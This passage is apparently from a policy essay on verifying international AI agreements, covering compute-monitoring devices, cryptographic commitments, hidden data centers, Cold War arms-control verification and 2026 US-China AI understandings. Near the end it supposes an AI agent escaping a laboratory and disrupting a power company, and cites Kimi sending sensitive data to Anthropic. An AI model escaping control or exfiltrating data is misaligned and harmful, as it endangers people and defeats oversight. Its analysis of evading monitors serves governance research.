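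A company that achieves 50% utilization but claims 30% can declare 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hide another 5.2 × 10²⁴. The November 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hidden run could be about five times the limit. It would also be larger than the run that produced DeepSeek's R1, which the draft estimates at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

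To keep the hidden run below the ban's threshold, the monitor would have to know utilization to within about four percentage points, or to within 0.4 points for 100,000 chips.

A monitor could close the gap by assuming that every company achieves 50% utilization, but it would then wrongly accuse honest companies that achieve less. Suppose an honest company declared 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 4.3 million chip-hours at 50% utilization. If the company achieved only 30%, its chips would have run for 7.2 million hours, and the extra 2.9 million would look like secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could help such companies run their chips more efficiently. They acknowledge that transferring technology between rivals would be awkward, but they expect the gains to be limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% already.

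Power readings can narrow the estimate, but the relationship between power and work is complicated. A chip may repeat a calculation because that is faster than fetching the earlier result from memory, so it does more work than the model needs. Temperature also affects the relationship. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of the run varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A monitor could also rerun the declared job on similar chips and compare the two patterns of power use over time, but researchers have not established how easily an owner could fake the pattern.

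Baker and colleagues conclude that devices outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate significant error. They expect these devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, because a given amount of computing will produce better models as algorithms improve.

### Sealing the data before anyone sees it

Harack and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments to let a foreign government check a company's data or model without seeing it. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data, normally combined with a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about the data. The string reveals nothing useful, but the company can't later substitute different data, because it would produce a different string.

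A check would go roughly as follows:

1. While the chips are working, a device in the network calculates commitments for the code, the parameters and the data that pass through it, and sends them straight to the monitoring government.

2. The monitoring government stores the strings. The company keeps the data.

3. Later, the company sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data center, which the two governments have built together, inspected and guarded.

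4. Computers there decrypt the data, calculate the strings again and compare them with the stored ones. A match confirms that the company has handed over the data it committed to.

5. The monitoring government runs its tests, which the company does not see. One test might search the training data for forbidden biological material, and another might measure the model's hacking ability.

6. Only a short result leaves the building, such as "pass" or "fail".

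The chips themselves, rather than a network device, could make the commitments through confidential computing. This security feature runs an agreed program on encrypted data from several parties and shows them only the result. Some leading chips already have it. A data center could use both methods, so anyone cheating would have to defeat two separate systems.

This arrangement would let Chinese officials test an unreleased American model without obtaining a copy. As with any test, the model might be more capable than its score indicated.

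A commitment proves that the company did not change the recorded data afterwards, but not that the network device recorded everything. Data could bypass the device through another cable, so inspectors would have to check the equipment at the start and then watch for changes with cameras and other sensors. Even a complete record of what enters and leaves a building may mislead, because a company could disguise the output of a secret job as ordinary traffic.

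The neutral data center would also be a prime target for spies, since it would process some of the most valuable secrets of both countries' companies. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data center was believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state skilled in hacking. The two governments would also have to agree on where to put the center and what would happen to it if one of them withdrew.

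### Why devices outside the chip may come first

Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement governments could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
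| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centers | Set rules for the computations they run | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

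Because of the political limits, the country sending chips or knowledge must accept the risk of misuse. In a "chips for safety" exchange, both sides could therefore verify the delivery now, but it would be several years before the United States could properly verify the promise made in return.

The conclusion that data centers could be checked is a forecast about equipment that engineers have not yet built at scale. Harack and colleagues did make some assumptions that would make checking harder, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

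Harack and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to be ready before new features inside it, for three reasons. A tap or sensor has a narrow purpose, so engineers can keep it simple and both governments can examine it closely. It also doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory. And it can be added to existing data centers. They think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort.

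Adding a new feature to the chip would probably require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, which guard their designs closely. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, so they couldn't rule out a hidden function. Once released, chips with the new feature would take several years to become a meaningful share of those in use. This delay applies only to new features, since some chips already support confidential computing.

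The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a whole country. Baker and colleagues calculate that keeping the error small might take a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of deploying taps at scale.

Some parts of these schemes have been tested in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, to run safety tests on confidential material. Programmers have also published a limited version of the signed certificates. But these trials involved willing partners, and a treaty monitor would face a government that might be trying to cheat. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on how chips are used among the methods that need significant research before anyone can apply them.

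Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from a meeting in Venice that highlighted the need for verification. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University, signed it alongside Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement is some evidence that influential Chinese academics accept the aim, but it does not commit them to any particular device. Huawei has worked on confidential computing for its own chips.

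The Chinese government would probably be more suspicious, because it has complained about possible backdoors in the H20. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use the same simple, open design, inspect random samples and take some devices apart. That would address the complaint about hidden functions better than a manufacturer's assurance, but Beijing would still have to let the devices into its data centers.

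### How small a hidden data center can be

Devices inside known data centers cannot monitor chips that a government has hidden. How much this matters depends on the size of the training run that an agreement is meant to prevent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes very low limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The draft also includes a registry of chip locations. Companies could go on using existing models, so monitors would first have to distinguish ordinary use from training, which is easier than finding out what a model is learning.

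The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limits on training. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal number of unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule within weeks, but could hardly carry out a banned run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft, chose strict limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. It concedes that the treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, might expose sensitive information and lacks political support.

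Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft with seven other proposals in July 2026. Seven of the eight include inspectors at data centers, six include satellites, and four include devices both inside and outside the chip. Four of the eight set a limit on training, and the draft's is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* allow up to 10²⁷, about 250 times the draft's figure for DeepSeek's R1.

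Koopmanschap and Barten asked which checks would fail first if governments had to lower the limits as algorithms improved. Efforts to find hidden data centers would fail first. Supervising known chips would become more expensive but would still work, and tracking new chips would remain feasible.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most undisguised sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a site that size needs about 10 MW and large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 may have the same cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes mainly from one test of an image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. They do not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think this would be difficult.

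The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each proposal's limit at 40% utilization.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP | *Toward a Global Regime*, 10²⁵ FLOP | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
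| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Under a limit of 10²⁷, a monitor would only have to look for sites large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding them, whereas under the draft treaty's stricter limit, a container of chips could carry out a banned run in less than a year. The stricter limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't address how Washington and Beijing would each check that the other was honestly enforcing the rules at home, which matters a great deal between rivals.

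### Research that needs only eight chips

Limits on training also become less effective if researchers find better methods, so the draft treaty would restrict some AI research. In June 2026 Scher published a catalog of 28 ways to check such restrictions. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that declare themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

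For declared chips, inspectors could review training code for new methods, scan users' exchanges with models for forbidden research, or review training data. They could also check readings such as power use for signs of experiments, or allow the chips to run only approved models.

Reviewing training code is useful even against a secret laboratory. The laboratory might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If all large clusters are supervised, inspectors could notice a method that was unknown before the agreement. A government with a large hidden cluster would escape this check.

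The experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without supervision, so two such projects could run at once without breaking its chip rule.

Finding secret projects would therefore depend on the whistleblowers and intelligence gathering that Scher favours. Both would be straightforward to introduce, as would interviews and signed statements from several employees. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, which is few enough for governments to watch. But AI systems may soon do much of this research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model, but might have hardly any staff who could report it.

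## Cold War agreements: counting launchers and leaving out underground tests

American and Soviet negotiators also found some activities much easier to monitor than others. A nuclear explosion in the air scattered radioactive debris that aircraft could collect, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. The negotiators usually limited the activities and weapons they could monitor, though a few times each side accepted promises it could not check.

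### How a bomb could pass for an earthquake

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to check a complete ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the air and the sea would be easy to detect. But a bomb buried deep enough releases no debris, so the only evidence detectable from far away is the shaking of the ground. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains why that evidence for a breach of a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty seemed weak.

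In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check whether the ground at distant stations first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. But the first movement is often lost in background noise, and a cheating government could reverse the reading at its own stations by switching a few wires.

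The scientists also had very little data. By the time they met, the United States had carried out only one fully contained underground test, of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT). After more tests that autumn, American officials raised the estimate of the smallest explosion that the proposed network of stations could reliably identify from 5 kilotons to 20. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton bomb, but the true number turned out to be about zero.

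Part of the error came from converting the strength of a seismic signal into the size of a bomb. Romney apparently used the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the explosive force in kilotons. By this formula, a signal of magnitude 4.75 means a bomb of about 19 kilotons. Seismologists later found that m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries the waves better. There the same signal means only 2.5 kilotons, so a monitoring network could have caught much smaller Soviet tests than American officials thought.

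Other findings gave sceptics better grounds for doubt. In December 1961 American scientists set off a 3-kiloton device 350 metres down in New Mexico. Seismic readings put it at a depth of about 130 km, where only an earthquake could have happened. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel thought ten was more realistic. Such a cavity was also hard to dig. By 1965 one American project to test the idea had spent more than its $3.2 million estimate without starting on the cavity.

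Because seismic readings could not settle every case, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of some suspicious events.

### Seven inspections or three

In 1960 Washington asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the aim was to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events there, which implies about 100 events a year. By August 1962, new data had led American officials to expect only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more, and they lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections.

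Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had sometimes offered two or three inspections and sometimes refused any. In December 1962 he wrote to President John F. Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had said eight to ten. Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviet Union again said it might allow two or three. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

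Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither seven nor three came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union had 12 unidentified earthquakes a year, inspectors picked events at random, and a visit always exposed a test.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
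|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 54% |
| 5 | 68% | 96% |

Seven inspections would have deterred a single test much better than three. But developing a new weapon usually takes several tests, and even three inspections would have made a series of them very risky.

Khrushchev objected to the inspectors themselves, as the transparency-security tradeoff would predict. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to go on testing. The Senate probably would not have approved a complete ban even if the two leaders had settled on five inspections.

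In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August, does not mention verification, and each government relied on its own instruments.

Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty helped to make such tests routine, partly because Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs a large underground programme in return for their support. But the United States and the Soviet Union were already competing. Both had tested underground in 1961 and would probably have gone on testing somewhere without the treaty. The treaty hardly slowed the development of weapons, but it achieved one of its main purposes by greatly reducing radioactive fallout, the main reason the public had turned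 against testing.

### Silos and submarine tubes

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with two agreements. One limited missile defenses. The other, which was to last five years, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
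| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could go above its 1972 number of submarine missile tubes only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. The agreement had no inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

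Negotiators had discussed limiting missiles in the 1960s but limited launchers instead. According to Coe and Vaynman, they did so because American satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. Counting warheads would have been harder still, since they sit under the missile's nose cone and someone would have had to inspect them at the silo.

The United States accepted fewer launchers because it had more warheads and more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. It had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 a year. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, acknowledges that Moscow may not have intended to go much further anyway.

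### More warheads on each missile

Since 1970 the United States had been fitting missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. According to the American briefing notes, MIRVs were expected to raise the number of warheads on land-based Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos.

The Soviet Union had no MIRVs in service in 1972. In June 1979 it declared 608 land-based launchers and 144 submarine tubes for missiles with MIRVs, in a list published by the Federation of American Scientists. Its total number of launchers had barely changed, from 2,358 to 2,348. The United States declared 550 land-based launchers and 496 submarine tubes for missiles with MIRVs.

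The estimates below assume one warhead on each missile without MIRVs. For missiles with MIRVs, they assume three on each American land-based missile, ten on each submarine missile and six on each Soviet land-based missile. Six is the middle figure for the three Soviet types, which could carry four, six and ten.

| Force | Launchers in 1972 | Launchers in 1979 | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads in 1979 |
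|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,200 |
| American, submarine | 656 | 656 | 656 | 5,100 |
| Soviet, land-based | 1,618 | 1,398 | 1,618 | 4,400 |

The number of American warheads on these missiles roughly quadrupled while the number of launchers stayed the same. SALT I allowed this because it let both countries modernise and replace their missiles. The American build-up was already under way before the agreement, but because SALT I forbade new silos, adding warheads was the obvious way to expand a land-based force.

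The SALT limits also left out other weapons. In 1972 the American delegation wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they would be hard to monitor, but the Soviet side refused. The later SALT II treaty counted land-based missiles only if they could fly more than 5,500 km, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km, which could reach targets throughout Western Europe. The SS-20 replaced older missiles and Moscow had military reasons to want it, so the limits may have had little to do with the decision to deploy it, but they did nothing to discourage it.

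### Counting what a missile could carry

By the mid-1970s both governments wanted to limit MIRVs, although satellites still could not show which missiles had them. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

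The SALT II treaty of 1979 made the limit on missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) workable through a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule also covered launchers, so a silo built for such a missile counted toward the limit whatever was inside.

If a country had 300 missiles of one type, each with a single warhead, and tested one with six, all 300 would count towards its MIRV limit. The country would gain nothing by secretly adding warheads to the other 299, because those missiles already counted. The other side could therefore watch test flights instead of looking inside silos. It could do this from ships, aircraft and ground stations by tracking the falling warheads with radar and recording the missile's radio signals.

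The treaty also barred each country from testing its existing missiles with more warheads than before, and limited new types of land-based missile to ten warheads each. Together these rules capped the number of warheads without anyone counting them.

This approach led to overcounting, because some of the 608 Soviet launchers probably held single-warhead versions of missiles that the Soviet Union had also tested with several warheads. Two missile fields in Ukraine had missiles with and without MIRVs in similar-looking silos, and Moscow eventually agreed to count all of them as MIRVed.

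The rule also depended on each side being able to monitor the other's tests. Egel and Vaynman (2021) say in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union broke the treaty by encrypting test data that the United States needed for verification. The US Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

### Cruise missiles at sea

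The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, went much further. Among other checks, it let inspectors visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles. But it did not limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, which had troubled the negotiators for years.

Moscow wanted a binding limit on sea-launched cruise missiles because the American navy was much stronger. The Americans replied that nobody could check whether such a limit was being kept. Their Tomahawk cruise missile came in nuclear and conventional versions that looked alike, and the same ships could carry both. The navy also refused to say which of its ships had nuclear weapons, and did not want Soviet inspectors on board to find out.

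Distance and access were bigger obstacles than detector technology. In July 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, but they had to put their instrument on the missile's launch tube.

The two governments exchanged politically binding declarations instead of setting a limit in the treaty. Each promised to tell the other every year how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles it planned to deploy at sea over the next five years, and never to deploy more than 880. Neither side could inspect the other's ships.

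Washington gave up little, since the ceiling of 880 was more than twice the number of nuclear Tomahawks it ever bought. Moscow wanted more than a ceiling and a yearly forecast, but it could have lost the reductions in START by holding out for inspections. The declarations are weak evidence that such promises hold, because within two months President George H. W. Bush had decided to take the missiles off American ships altogether.

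### The announcements of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises on 5 October, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia added to them in January 1992. The governments signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

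Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. That gap was more than four times the number of warheads Bush had promised to destroy, so Washington could not have told from the total whether Moscow was keeping its word.

Bush went ahead because he no longer needed most of these weapons. The Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, and short-range missiles fired from West Germany would have landed in countries that were now friendly, so the United States would have lost little if Moscow cheated. Acting quickly also mattered more than being certain that Moscow would comply. A failed coup in August had raised fears that Moscow would lose control of its warheads, and START had taken nine years to negotiate.

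Gorbachev had similar reasons to agree. He wanted the weapons out of the other Soviet republics and could no longer afford to compete. Russia finished moving the tactical warheads back to its own territory by May 1992.

The promises probably led to the destruction of thousands of Soviet warheads, since most later estimates put Russia's tactical stock at 1,000 to 2,000. But nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many it destroyed or when. American officials have since accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, but without agreed numbers or inspections they have had no procedure for settling the dispute.

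### Monitoring or politics

Scholars disagree about whether the limits of monitoring or the politics of each side determined what these agreements covered. Coe and Vaynman argue that the limits of monitoring did, comparing SALT I with a similar American proposal of 1964 to freeze the numbers of missiles and bombers. The 1964 plan required inspections of weapons and factories, which Moscow refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want inspections in their own factories either. Coe and Vaynman argue that a freeze became possible once better satellites made inspections unnecessary.

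The Soviet Union also had much more reason to accept a freeze in 1972 than in 1964. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have left it behind in numbers of weapons. By 1972 it had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. The United States had already been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960, though the pictures improved a good deal over the decade.

Politics is at least as important in Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), which examines the other half of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American officials who hoped to stabilise the arms race wanted to ban missile defenses entirely, partly because a ban on testing as well as deployment would be easier to check. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States would eventually be better at missile defense and wanted to keep the right to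 test it.

Congress also influenced the outcome. In 1969 the Senate had split 50–50 over paying for the first phase of an American missile defense system, and Laird turned to a treaty mainly to hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow at home. The negotiators agreed to let each side build two defensive bases and continue testing, under technical rules about radars and test sites that were harder to verify than a total ban.

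The American position on MIRVs is also hard to explain by monitoring alone. In April 1970 Washington proposed a ban that required on-site inspections, which it had good reason to expect Moscow to reject. Moscow proposed banning production but allowing testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Maurer notes that some American strategists saw an advantage in arms control because it would move the competition from numbers to technology, where they expected to win.

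The negotiators seem to have chosen what to count mainly by what they could monitor, and to have set the limits mainly for political reasons. SALT I limited silos rather than missiles because satellites could count silos, but its limits of 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union were what each country already had or was building.

The test ban is the clearest case of monitoring improving without a matching agreement. In the 1960s seismologists found that earthquakes produce waves along the earth's surface that are, on average, more than six times as strong as those from explosions of the same magnitude. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had demanded in 1963. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

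## Whether a bargain can include what cannot be monitored

Between September and November 2026 the United States and China reached three understandings about AI. They would set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, exchange methods of testing models, and keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has announced a way to check whether the other complies. Their trade promises, by contrast, were made in tonnes and dollars, and customs officers can count what arrives.

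### A channel, an exchange and a principle

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

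Xi came to Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and wrote that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry listed a dialogue and a channel among eight points of consensus (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Both governments therefore agree in writing that there should be a channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

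The trade results were far more specific. China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and the two governments agreed on better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction.

A week after the summit, Bessent was still planning to propose the notification process and said he thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In mid-November the process was not yet working, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA (2026).

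In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The military understanding is the least well documented. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and VOA reports that it appears in no written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, with no mention of armed forces.

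Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement in one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, that would violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation.

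### The nuclear statement of 2024

Two years earlier, the two countries had agreed on a narrower version of the same principle. After President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the two countries had never agreed on this before. The White House called the agreement an important statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

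The 2024 statement has a published text and a clear subject, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Such decisions are rare and momentous, whereas armed forces make thousands of smaller ones a day, many with the help of software. But Washington and Beijing arranged no checks in 2024 either, and an outside observer cannot tell whether a launch system needs a president's order.

The United States also gave up nothing by making the statement, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. China probably gave up little, since its leaders control nuclear weapons tightly and have no obvious wish to hand that control to a machine.

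| Understanding | Where the wording comes from | What each side gave up | Announced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, 2024 | A White House statement | The option of letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' summaries of the summit | Some secrecy about accidents, once the channel works | None |
| Testing practices, November 2026 | Bessent's speech | Some knowledge of test methods | None, though each side can see what it receives |
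| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | The option of letting AI start a major operation, or perhaps make any military decision | None |

None of these is an offset, because neither side made a concession in another field to get it. Washington kept chips out of the September talks and tightened its rule on renting them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

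The incident channel partly enforces itself, because a government sometimes benefits from reporting its own accidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and disrupts an American power company. Beijing would have good reason to call Washington, which is less likely to retaliate for an accident than for an attack. But if the agent did its damage inside China, silence would protect the laboratory and the officials responsible for it, and Washington might never find out. Some incidents that would embarrass the government reporting them will therefore probably go unreported.

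Sometimes one country holds information that the other needs. Bessent cited an incident in which Moonshot's Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An American warning would have been valuable to Beijing, but an American intelligence agency might have preferred to say nothing and read the data.

Exchanging testing methods is closer to a delivery, because each side can try out what it receives, for example on an open-weight model that both can download. But neither can tell whether the other has withheld its best tests, as CAISI has good reason to do with PortBench.

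### When cheating pays

Each government gives up little by keeping these promises, so they are weak evidence of whether the United States could safely sell chips in return for a Chinese promise about training data. On the strict view it could not, because governments can bargain only over what they can monitor. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) makes the milder claim that a state able to observe only large weapons, such as ships and missiles, may be willing to negotiate only about those.

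The reasoning behind the strict view fits into one condition. A government will keep a promise if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the other side finds a breach in time, L is the loss that the other side's response would cause, and G is the gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model uses a similar condition, with the loss of a continuing reward as the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 from the American response if caught. If the United States would catch 80% of breaches of a promise about chips, China's expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × 20 = 16, more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps the promise. If the United States would catch only 10% of breaches of a promise about data, the expected loss is 2, and China does better by cheating. With these numbers, China keeps a promise only if the chance of detection is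 above 50%.

| Promise | p | L | G | p × L | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| Data | 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | No |
| Data, with much better detection | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Data, with a much harsher response | 0.1 | 120 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Data, with a much smaller gain from cheating | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Data, with some of each | 0.3 | 30 | 8 | 9 | Yes |

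A harsher response is the quickest fix in theory but the least believable. To threaten a loss of 120, Washington might have to cancel most of its trade with China, which would also hurt American companies, and it would have to act on evidence as ambiguous as a pattern of suspicious accounts. Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington would follow through.

Putting chips and data into one package doesn't help much either, because a cheat can break whichever promise is hardest to monitor. If a breach of either promise ended both halves of the deal, and China lost 40 as a result, it would be even less tempted to cheat on chips. But if it cheated only on data, it would still face just a 10% chance of losing 40. Its expected loss would be 4, and its gain would be 10.

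The chance of detection also has to count only violations found in time. Daley points out that a monitor who finds a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late to prevent it. If inspectors would eventually find 80% of forbidden runs, but only half of those before training ends, p falls to 0.4 and the expected loss to 8, and the promise about chips fails too.

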